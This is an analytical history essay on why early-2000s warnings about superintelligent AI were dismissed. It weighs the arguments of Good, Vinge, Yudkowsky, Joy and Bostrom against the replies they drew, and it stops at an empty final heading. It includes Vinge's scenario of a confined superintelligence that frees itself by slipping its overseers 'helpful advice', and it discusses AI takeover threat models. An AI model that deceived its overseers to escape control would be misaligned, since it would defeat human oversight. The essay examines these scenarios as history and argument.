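# Why early-2000s warnings about superintelligent AI were dismissed as paranoia, and how the dismissals compare with the arguments

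## Who was warning about superintelligent machines around 2000?

Around 2000, a small number of people warned that machines more intelligent than humans could bring humanity to an end. Most of them were regulars on a few internet mailing lists. They were concerned with superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, and with what philosophers now call existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Many people who heard the warnings ignored them or laughed, some took them for a symptom of religious longing or a disordered mind, and a few responded with counterarguments.

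An objection gives a reason to think that some premise or step of a warning is wrong, while a dismissal rejects the warning without addressing its premises. One common sort of dismissal rests on the genetic fallacy, judging a claim false because of where it came from or why somebody believes it. The temptation to dismiss warnings about superintelligence this way was strong because they came from an unusual source, and the people who talked about superintelligence disagreed sharply over whether to fear it at all.

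### Good, Vinge and the word "Singularity"

The idea was already old by 2000. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He later called this process, in which each step speeds up or enlarges the next, an intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects Good's 1959 remark along with others going back to 1863. lukeprog is the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who had a stake in the matter because he then ran an institute devoted to the danger.

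Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in this context. His 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" predicted a point after which smarter-than-human minds would make the future unforeseeable. Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined. In a passage that lukeprog reproduced, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years of thinking for the prisoner take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free, even if his only advantage over his masters was speed.

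Writers of the period used "Singularity" in several senses, which made the term harder for outsiders to follow. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a mailing-list post from July 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), complained that some people had confused Vinge's idea with a purely mathematical singularity, in which a hyperbola fitted to world population goes to infinity in 2029. He reserved the word for the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours, after which human forecasts stop working. A year and a half earlier, however, he had also used it for a goal, the existence of at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

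### From the Extropians list to SL4

Most of these conversations were among transhumanists, who believe humans should use technology to overcome their present limits, including ageing and death. In the 1990s they talked mainly on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, so there is little public record of the list's first years.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described the list fondly. Its members liked spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, the ethics of a stateless society, and heated debates about policy in the remote future. They also complained that nobody talked enough about what to do now, that nobody on the list had the resources to do it, and that too many posts were poor.

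The conversation could still draw in serious people. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. His full list of invitees, printed in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Being invited doesn't mean they endorsed the idea or even replied. The fifteen posts from the Extropians mailing list in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) come from eight writers, including Vinge and Yudkowsky.

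Yudkowsky, then 19, started his own list in March 1999 in response to the complaints. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and enthusiasts with spare time. The next list was SL4, whose first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

The name stands for "shock level 4". Yudkowsky had drawn up a scale of how much future a person can contemplate calmly, with the technology of everyday life at level 0 and the Singularity at level 4. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a Californian group concerned with nanotechnology, told readers that they had found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked "flaky". Yudkowsky predicted that a gap of one level between speaker and listener produces enthusiasm, a gap of two produces either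 wild enthusiasm or disbelief, a gap of three frightens people, and a gap of four can get the speaker burned at the stake.

So Yudkowsky named the SL4 list after the topics he expected outsiders to find hardest to hear. Its description, preserved in the web directory Curlie, included superintelligence, "Jupiter Brains" (computers the size of a planet) and "Apotheosis" among the topics. Every post was supposed to show at least one of four virtues: intelligence, fun, importance and future shock. Yudkowsky wrote in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list usually preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics, so a curious newcomer could easily have read about Jupiter Brains before reading any argument.

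### The Singularity Institute

On 1 January 2000, a few weeks before SL4 opened, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long plan for creating superintelligence about as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 2000). This will surprise readers who know him only for predicting doom. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes human ability. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better.

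He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war. "To win, we need to create an AI", he wrote, and to avoid losing, people had to outrace nanotechnology. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians, and he told his readers to prepare to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He also expected opponents to accuse his side of plotting the end of humanity.

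The plan called for a non-profit organisation, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Timelines Wiki dates the founding to 27 July, while *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article of the time, gives 22 July. According to the article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians list, and they set the Institute up in Atlanta. It hired its second full-time employee only in March 2004, and a fund-raising drive that summer and autumn brought in $35,000 over three months.

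The Singularity Institute's founders wrote on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced its tax-exempt status in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, where he said its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that would become the first transhuman mind. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the organisation began in order to accelerate AI and turned to managing its risks in 2005.

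That summary is fair about the beginning but somewhat oversimplifies the date. "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are, and remain, beneficial to humans, was part of the Institute's stated purpose from the start, and in June 2001 the Institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. But his view of how much could go wrong seems to have changed. Timelines Wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. If that is right, Yudkowsky, who became the best-known person giving this warning, founded the Institute before he was fully convinced of the danger.

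### Kurzweil and Moravec, who welcomed the machines

Far more people learned of these ideas from two popular books. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at the start of 1999. The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec had published *Robot* a few weeks earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, though other accounts date both books to 1999.

Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with machines and gaining something close to immortality. Moravec expected machines to reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and thought of them as "children of our minds".

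Moravec acknowledged that the robots' human parents would not fare well. The computer scientist Bill Joy grew alarmed as he read *Robot*, and Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted the passage in which Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America. Those animals were isolated until a land bridge rose at Panama, and within a few thousand years slightly more efficient mammals from the north had displaced almost all of them. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. Taxes on robot labour might let people live very comfortably, perhaps for a long time, but on Joy's reading Moravec expected robots to replace us eventually.

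Moravec had explained why he would go ahead anyway in an earlier book, published in 1988. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would sooner or later destroy a culture that stood still, and that only a bigger and more capable one had a chance of lasting. His argument resembles Yudkowsky's for racing against nanotechnology, since both justify building something dangerous on the grounds that something else will kill us if we don't.

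### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Joy drew the opposite conclusion, and he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. The magazine *Wired* published his essay in April 2000. He traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and then to Kurzweil's book, including a passage it quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

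His argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, with AI included only as part of robotics. He thought these technologies differed from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves, so a single robot or organism could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone might be enough to use these technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or a single person. Companies were also developing them for profit, outside the control of government laboratories.

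Joy expected new molecular electronics to keep computers improving for another thirty years, so that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. Once one such robot existed, it was "only a small step to a robot species" that could make evolved copies of itself. The step from powerful hardware to an intelligent robot is the weak one, because Joy said almost nothing about what program the hardware would run. He did say that he had spent twenty years trying and failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted. He saw this as a reason to worry more, since it had taught him that engineers overrate their designs.

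Joy was more careful about extinction than the essay's title suggests. He gave no probability of his own but cited two by other people. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". If extinction was likely or even possible, Joy asked, shouldn't people proceed with great caution?

He then considered possible solutions. He thought colonists who fled to other planets would probably take the problem with them, and defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant no longer developing the technologies judged too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally before the treaty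 of 1972. He admitted that technologies with a commercial market would be much harder to police. Inspectors would need access to private companies, and scientists would need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report their colleagues.

### Three positions that outsiders took for one

All these people believed that machines could surpass humans within a few decades, but they disagreed about what to do. Kurzweil and Moravec welcomed the prospect, Joy wanted to relinquish the technology, and Yudkowsky's institute planned to build superintelligent AI safely before anyone else did. These aims were incompatible. Successful relinquishment would have shut the institute down, and a long delay in AI would, by the reasoning of Yudkowsky's plan, have left humanity exposed to nanotechnological war.

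The difference matters when judging the replies. Calling near-immortality through robotics a fantasy is an objection to Kurzweil but not to Joy, who didn't want it. Showing that no government could enforce relinquishment answers Joy's proposal but not his fear, and doesn't address the Institute's position at all. Only an objection to their shared belief that such machines are possible and fairly near applies to all three.

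Outsiders did confuse Yudkowsky's views with Kurzweil's. The science writer John Horgan recalls, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was easy to make because the two men shared a vocabulary and Kurzweil had joined the Institute's advisory board in late 2004.

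### What AI could do in 2000

None of them could point to a machine that looked dangerous. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess, and the best programs for the board game Go still lost to competent amateurs. Even Yudkowsky, who hoped for a seed AI within ten years, said the best existing AI was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat had written around the start of the 1980s. Eurisko had done some original things in game-playing and computer chip design. Attempts to replace human experts had failed so often that Yudkowsky called that business "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI", and he proposed starting with something more modest, a tool to help programmers find bugs.

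Joy said more bluntly that in all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. The machines he knew so clearly lacked the ability to "think" that intelligent ones had always seemed very far off. The robots he mentioned as already on the market were pets.

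## How did researchers, journalists and the public respond?

An editor at Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, also brought up robot pets in March 2000. The editor's post, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, announced a free event at Stanford where Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy would discuss whether machines might soon overtake people. The editor suggested that whether computers could be conscious at all was a more basic question, and wrote, "Aibo, after all, is not Fido", referring to Sony's robot dog.

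The notice drew 326 comments. One reader took it for a hoax because the event fell on 1 April, there would be no webcast, and anyone who wanted a video had to email the organisers after the 1st. Another wrote that the average human seemed to get more stupid every year, so the forecast that a cheap computer would be thirty times smarter than the average human by 2040 might well come true.

Others argued seriously, often about consciousness or whether anyone could build a thinking machine at all. One commenter said complete artificial intelligence was impossible because people would have to be better than themselves to create it. Somebody replied that a stone axe cuts better than a hand. Joy's fear depends less on consciousness than the editor supposed. As one reader pointed out, a new strain of flu could kill most of humanity without being particularly intelligent.

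In a thread that also contained April Fool jokes, a few commenters discussed the danger directly and fairly outlined a dispute that is still going on. One wrote that most clever machines would have no reason to do anything, but that people had "better watch out" once a self-replicating one appeared with a drive of its own. Another expected a runaway nanobot to consume every living thing if its only goal were to copy itself, and doubted that anyone could give a machine ethics it could not reprogram. A sceptic complained that the people raising the alarm imagined builders skilful enough to make something that reasons far better than we do, yet unable to give it morals. Someone replied that the builders might not care to, given how companies behave.

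By December 2000, people joking about AI had an easy subject in HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because the year 2001 was about to begin. *The Real HAL* (2000), a three-sentence post on the technology news site Techdirt, passed on a CNN report that machines like HAL were a bit closer than readers might have guessed. The writer joked that it would still be a long while before anyone had to deal with homicidal computers in space. The post gave no reason for this forecast, though hardly anyone would expect one in something so short.

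### "Luddite"

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and calling someone a Luddite suggests that they fear technology itself. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000) clearly uses the label this way. Kevin Kilty had read Joy's essay because the magazine *Brill's Content* called it brilliant and put Joy on its list of influential people for 2000, but it badly disappointed him. He wrote of "centuries of such Luddite worrying", page after page of handwringing, and one premise that "some guy living in a Montana cabin" might have dreamt up. The last remark mocked Joy for quoting Kaczynski, and it is a pure example of the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by its source. Kilty also claimed that Joy had described his own concerns as "New Luddite" thinking.

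Kilty called names, but he also answered the essay premise by premise. Joy had relayed the worry that machines would make most people superfluous, and that an elite might then get rid of them. Kilty replied that the most technological economy on Earth was having trouble finding enough workers. That was true in 2000, but Joy was writing about 2030. Kilty also disputed Moravec's claim that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. He said that individuals die but species hang on, and he called extinction a mysterious process that does not depend only on competition. Even if he was right about the biology, this offers little reassurance, because many people could die while the species survived.

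Kilty's best objection was to Joy's claim that an intelligent robot would arrive by 2030 and that a robot species was then only a small step away. He wrote that Joy had "not the tiniest shred of an argument" for it, and this is indeed the weak step in Joy's essay. Kilty did not conclude that such robots were impossible, but he thought them so distant and uncertain that worrying too much and neglecting the work at hand was the greater danger.

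He finished by saying that he didn't know whether there would be a robot species in 2030, but he was willing to bet that somewhere a copy of "Windows 2030" would crash with a blue screen. Joy had also argued from the unreliability of software, but he reached the opposite conclusion.

### Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon

Professional researchers were no more united. On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon University marked the opening of a new computer centre with a one-day conference on whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* covered it with amused disbelief. The reporter described most of the panel as "true believers" and recalled that one of them, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. The reporter remarked that, fifteen years after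 that deadline, a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher without smashing the crystal.

Simon's failed prediction is a reason to trust the field less when it names another date, since it has been wrong by decades. But that failure bears only on when the machines will come, and the speakers at the conference were mainly arguing about whether machines smarter than us would do our bidding or destroy us. Joy appeared in a recorded interview and asked, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" People at the conference treated the danger as a respectable topic, and most of the mockery came from the press.

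Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, disagreed with the other speakers. He began by saying that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not think society was willing "to invest billions of dollars" in robots that exceed human capabilities.

That is an objection rather than a dismissal, because Reddy named the step he thought would fail, and all three men relied on that step. Later events could also test his claim. The weakness of his objection is that nobody has to set out to surpass human beings. A company can pay for a slightly better machine because it is profitable, and then do it again, which is roughly the commercial process Joy had described. Reddy's doubts did not come from a general distrust of bold forecasts. In the same talk he promised a record of a person's every word and movement, from birth to death, stored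 for less than the price of a pizza, and conversations between the dead and their great-great-grandchildren.

Two other speakers offered partial reasons for calm. David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom Kaczynski had injured with a bomb, said that no computer would think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate, meaning that thought needs emotion, dreams and sensation as well as reasoning. Simon said that the villain in society is more often a human being than a misbehaving computer. Joy might have agreed, since he feared what one malicious person could do with the new technologies.

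### "Call me when you have running code"

On 19 April 2001, Declan McCullagh reported for *Wired* on "Creating Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's guidelines. The headline was "Making HAL Your Pal", so readers saw a rhyme about the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey* before they learned what problem the guidelines were supposed to solve.

McCullagh did treat the subject as news, however, and asked people in the field for their views. He later circulated part of Yudkowsky's emailed reaction to the article in *FC* (McCullagh, 2001), a message to his own mailing list, Politech.

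An unnamed researcher told McCullagh, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." The computer scientist Alon Halevy said that making a machine friendly would be relatively easy once it was intelligent.

Halevy and the unnamed researcher both thought the Institute was wasting its time, or at least working on the wrong thing, but only Halevy gave a reason. The other researcher's anonymity also makes it impossible to say how much that opinion should count. Halevy rejected a premise of the Institute's work, that friendliness is a hard problem in its own right. Someone who disagrees can dispute that specific claim, for instance by asking whether there would be time to add friendliness after intelligence, or whether a machine that was already intelligent would accept the change. The sceptic on Slashdot had made nearly the same point a year earlier and had received an answer.

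The unnamed researcher's verdict contains no argument for an opponent to answer, but it isn't foolish. "Creating Friendly AI" was partly a design document, and programmers have good reason to distrust designs that nobody has tried to run. Demanding code is a normal professional response to a proposal, but it fails as a response to a warning about what might happen once the code is running. A demonstration of that danger may come too late to be of use.

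Transhumanists gave the demand its warmest support. Yudkowsky complained on the Extropians list that day that, having convinced the transhumanists he was for real, he now had to go through the stage of "skeptical incredulity" again with the outside world. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, disagreed. He wrote that Yudkowsky was certainly a real person, but as to the project being real, "no way". He sided with the anonymous researcher, writing that "nothing convinces better than a killer demo."

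Adrian Tymes, another subscriber, agreed with Leitl and gave details that the researcher in *Wired* had left out. Many months earlier, Tymes had offered to help program part of Yudkowsky's plan, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes that never came. In Tymes's experience, people who keep a complex design in their heads can easily deceive themselves about how well they have organised it, and publishing even incomplete notes shows everyone what is missing. Yudkowsky replied within half an hour that the Institute's only full-time worker had other priorities. He added that he had written a paper in about a week when Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, asked how to make it friendly, and that Webmind had folded soon afterwards.

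Both critics took the danger seriously. Tymes thought there was at most a few percent chance that Yudkowsky's handling of the sudden publicity would determine whether the Singularity came before 2010 with Friendly AI or in 2030 or later with unfriendly AI. Leitl was alarmed about AI himself. By 30 April the list was debating how to keep AI at bay, and Yudkowsky was refusing to slow down unless somebody explained why that would reduce the risk, in as much detail as he had given for the opposite view. He said people like Joy treated a 60 percent risk of extinction and a 20 percent risk as the same total disaster, which he attributed to an "emotional intolerance" of such risks. A critic could therefore call the Institute's plan "worthless speculation" and still believe the warning. Counting scornful remarks without making this distinction would overstate how many people dismissed the danger.

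### Hawking and the films

Critics could hardly dismiss Stephen Hawking as an unknown with an unfinished program. On 1 September 2001, the German magazine *Focus* published an interview in which the Cambridge physicist warned of a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. Newspapers around the world picked it up, but most of them responded with references to films instead of arguments.

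*Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a wire story from Berlin, began "People get ready: the machines are coming". Rees, in the *New Zealand Herald*, wrote that Hawking had raised the spectre of a "Terminator-style future" and reminded readers that Arnold Schwarzenegger had starred in the film. IT World Canada found the remarks reminiscent of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film comparisons didn't deny the warning, and were probably the quickest way to introduce it to readers new to the subject. But they linked a claim about computers to fiction without suggesting how anyone might tell whether the claim was true.

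Newspapers also misreported what Hawking said. *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001), in *The Observer*, reported that computers "double their performance every month", but Hawking had said every eighteen months. Monthly doubling multiplies performance by about 4,000 in a year, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about 1.6. The headline also made genetic engineering his main remedy. For *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published on Kurzweil's website, Angelica (2001) obtained the original wording from Hawking. He had called genetic engineering slow, since the effect of a change takes about eighteen years to see, and he thought the urgent task was to connect brains directly to computers. Angelica blamed translation from English into German and back.

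The misreporting shaped the replies. The only critic Paton Walsh quoted, Sue Mayer, director of the policy group Genewatch, called it naive to think that genetic engineering would keep us ahead of computers. Her objection to the remedy is sensible, and if anything it makes the danger look worse. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) judged Hawking's view of accelerating machine intelligence "essentially on target". He made the same complaint as Mayer, that breeding better humans would be far too slow, and neither of them said that computers would not take over.

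On the Extropians mailing list, J. R. Molloy lamented that "another great brain succumbs to the myth of the monstrous machine". A subscriber using the name Zero Powers replied that Hawking was no dummy and that he would think twice before dismissing Hawking's ideas on any scientific subject. This reply relied on Hawking's reputation, just as mocking someone for having no reputation relies on the lack of one.

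Molloy's phrase had been the title of an August post on the same list, *The Myth of The Monstrous Machine*, which gave actual reasons for rejecting the Terminator story. The post argued that ordinary people would have AI on their side too, because the public owns most of the world's computing power. It also argued that intelligence is by definition for solving problems, so a superintelligence would have few problems left, and rebellion would not be one of them. The ownership argument has some force if no single system gets far ahead of the rest. The argument from definition fails because a machine could solve all its own problems without solving ours. The post also says that its writer would side with the superintelligence in a war against obstinate humans, which weakens its reassurance.

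### How common was dismissal?

No known survey from these years measured what researchers or the public thought of the warnings. The surviving evidence is posts and articles by people who cared enough to write them. Readers who were indifferent to Joy's essay left no record, so indifference is the response most likely to be missing, and it may well have been the most common.

On 16 December 2000, a member of the discussion site MetaFilter recommended an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, saying it made Joy's "neoapocalytic treatise" somewhat less frightening. Over the next two days, five people in the thread (MetaFilter, 2000) discussed whether Lanier should get over himself, whether the website Edge was a mutual admiration society, and whether the psychologist Steven Pinker deserved his fame. One of them remarked that every age compares the mind to its latest machine and that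 the comparison always breaks down somewhere, which could be the start of an objection. Nobody discussed whether Joy was right, though they weren't hostile to the question.

The Extropians' own discussions were also hard for outsiders to find. A commenter on lukeprog's timeline noticed that the site holding the list's archive from 1996 to 2003 blocked search engines from indexing it, so none of those posts appeared in Google. Few people can have read the arguments there and dismissed them.

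Not everyone laughed at the warnings. *Brill's Content* honoured Joy for his essay, and speakers at Carnegie Mellon debated his question for a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the journal *Futures* that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within fifty years, and that the possibility deserved serious attention because the consequences would be immense. Five commentators responded. In his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom noted that one of them, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention but objected to other points. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard posted *SIAI critique*, a detailed criticism of the Institute's guidelines, to SL4 itself (Hibbard 2003). The Institute replied, Hibbard responded, and a lively discussion followed. These examples don't show that serious engagement was typical, since academics who write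 commentaries are as unrepresentative as people who make jokes on Slashdot.

Some dismissals also came from within the transhumanist community. The sociologist James Hughes wrote in an essay on transhumanist politics that when catastrophic risks came up on the Extropians list, members generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or as acceptable given the rewards. Yudkowsky disputed his account in January 2002. Molloy's remarks fit Hughes's description and Leitl's don't, so it is hard to tell from a handful of posts whether members generally responded this way.

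Web searches of the SL4 and Extropians archives for "paranoia" and "paranoid" found no post from the period that applies either word to the warnings. These searches cover only fragments of the archives, so they may have missed some uses, and people may have used the words freely in conversation. But "paranoia" doesn't seem to have been the standard insult in writing. Some of the mockery was instead about the movement's optimism. In January 2001 Charlie Stross asked on the Extropians list why outsiders linked the movement so closely with "unmitigated optimism" that some circles saw it as a joke. Yudkowsky protested that nobody could accuse him of pure optimism, and that he took pride in pointing out "an ominous cloud of doom" whenever he was the first to spot one.

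## What did the people who gave the warnings argue?

The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's cloud of doom was scattered over a paper from 1965, a book-length web document, two works by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a great many emails. Put in order, it comes to five claims:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
2. Such machines could then improve themselves, or design better successors, and leave us far behind.
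3. Intelligence does not bring benevolence with it.
4. Most goals conflict with human survival when a much more capable agent pursues them.
5. People therefore have to design safety in before they build such a machine.

Anyone who thinks safety can wait has to dispute one of the other four claims, or the step from them to the conclusion. By 2003, writers had given real arguments for some of the claims, while others rested on a vivid example or the author's confidence.

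### Machines more intelligent than humans

I. J. Good wrote about an "explosion" in 1959 and gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963. He turned the talks into a paper, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, which reproduces his note on the paper's origins. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

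I. J. Good based his expectation of an ultraintelligent machine on how he thought the brain works. He wanted to take "more of the magic out of the brain" by explaining thought as the work of assemblies of nerve cells, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". If a physical mechanism does the thinking in the brain, an artificial mechanism can presumably think too, and it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were already as good as such mechanisms get.

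He was worse at predicting timing. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Less than a year of that century remained when SL4 opened.

Bostrom (2003) was more guarded in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He counted a mind as superintelligent only if it was far ahead of people in wisdom and social skills as well as in science. Deep Blue didn't qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community didn't qualify either, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

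His only claim about timing was that there was no good reason to think the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive was negligible. That claim is hard to refute, and it leaves sceptics to explain why the chance is tiny. So by 2003 the people giving the warnings had made a reasonably good case that superintelligent machines were possible. They had a much weaker case for expecting them soon, based on faster hardware and copying the brain's methods.

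### The intelligence explosion, with numbers

In his best-known passage, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that by definition outdoes people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than we could. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him, as organism.earth does by ending the sentence just before it. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the point about control, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

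"Unquestionably" is too strong, as a simple model shows. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a machine better by one unit, and each later round adds r times the gain of the round before. The gains are then 1, r, r², r³ and so on. The gains after the first add up to r times the total, S, so S = 1 + rS. If r is below 1, this gives S = 1/(1 − r).

At r = 0.5 the total is 2 units, so all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. At r = 0.9 the total is 10. At r = 1 every round adds another unit, so the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. At r = 1.1, the first fifty rounds add up to about 1,160 units.

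Good's premise, that a clever enough machine can design a better one, holds at every one of these values. It holds at r = 0.5, where the process fizzles out. To get an explosion he also needed a reason to expect each improvement to make the next one at least as large, and the passage doesn't contain one. (The model is crude. It counts rounds and not days, and nothing guarantees that r stays the same from one round to the next.)

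Later writers did offer reasons. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out that an AI could rewrite itself and add hardware, and that transistors switch much faster than neurons. He concluded that AIs might pass the human level and improve enormously, very quickly by human standards. Bostrom thought reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the second step might take days rather than years. Faster transistors are a good reason to think each round of improvement would be short, but a weaker reason to think r is high, because a fast AI can also run out of easy improvements quickly.

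In a December 2004 email to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky criticized an essay on the economic potential of AI for leaving out self-improvement entirely, which he called a "pretty severe omission". As an example of the right kind of feedback, where one gain funds the next, he described an AI that makes a billion dollars and is then given a new supercomputer by the company's directors.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the fullest early version of the argument in "Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. The chapter had circulated as a draft since August 2006. He noted that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each fission set off, on average, slightly more than one other.

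Yudkowsky contrasted an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average with one that triggers 1.0006. In the model above, the lower figure leads to a total of about 1,670 improvements, while the higher one lets the total grow without limit. The physicists had added material a little at a time, so the comparison explains how slow, steady work could end in a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that AI research will ever reach such a threshold.

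The Singularity Institute came to admit as much. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that each improvement makes AIs better at finding more, but that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They called the rate of improvement hard to estimate but gave two reasons to expect a high one. There may already be more than enough computers to run the right software by the time somebody writes it. Humans are also probably far from the best possible design for intelligence, since they are only the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on the returns from reinvested intelligence and still listed the subject as an open problem.

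Good asserted the explosion in 1965, others had given partial reasons for it by 2003, and ten years later its chief advocate still had not settled the size of r. The economist Robin Hanson was among those who attacked the argument on this point. However, the warning doesn't depend on an unlimited explosion. A tenfold gain from a starting point near the best human researchers might be dangerous enough, especially since, as Bostrom noted, an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. A low r would matter more for how much notice people got and whether they had time to correct their mistakes.

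### Why a clever machine might not be kind

In May 2001 Kurzweil's website published the Singularity Institute's short introduction for newcomers, *What is Friendly AI?* (KurzweilAI, 2001). It argued that evolution spent millions of years building both human kindness and human hostility, as complicated machinery with its own brain tissue, and that such machinery will not appear in source code by itself. On this view, expecting an AI to resent its masters is the same mistake as expecting it to love them.

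The Institute therefore thought Hollywood had got both benevolent and hostile AI "all wrong". A few months later, newspapers used the Terminator to explain Hawking's remarks, although the Institute, the best-organised group giving warnings, had already rejected that version of the danger.

Bostrom made the point with a now-famous example. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He found it just as plausible that one could want only to serve humanity, with no desire to liberate itself.

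Bostrom partly agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right. He expected a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than we do, so far as they have correct answers that evidence and reasoning can reach. But he thought that its original motivations would be up to its designers, and that a machine could know it ought to stop making paperclips without wanting to stop. Philosophers who believe that sincerely judging an act to be wrong gives someone a motive to avoid it will not easily accept this.

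By 2003, the people giving the warnings had a short argument that benevolence isn't guaranteed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed it into what he called the orthogonality thesis, that with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't establish how often real projects would produce minds with bad goals.

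### Yudkowsky's change of mind

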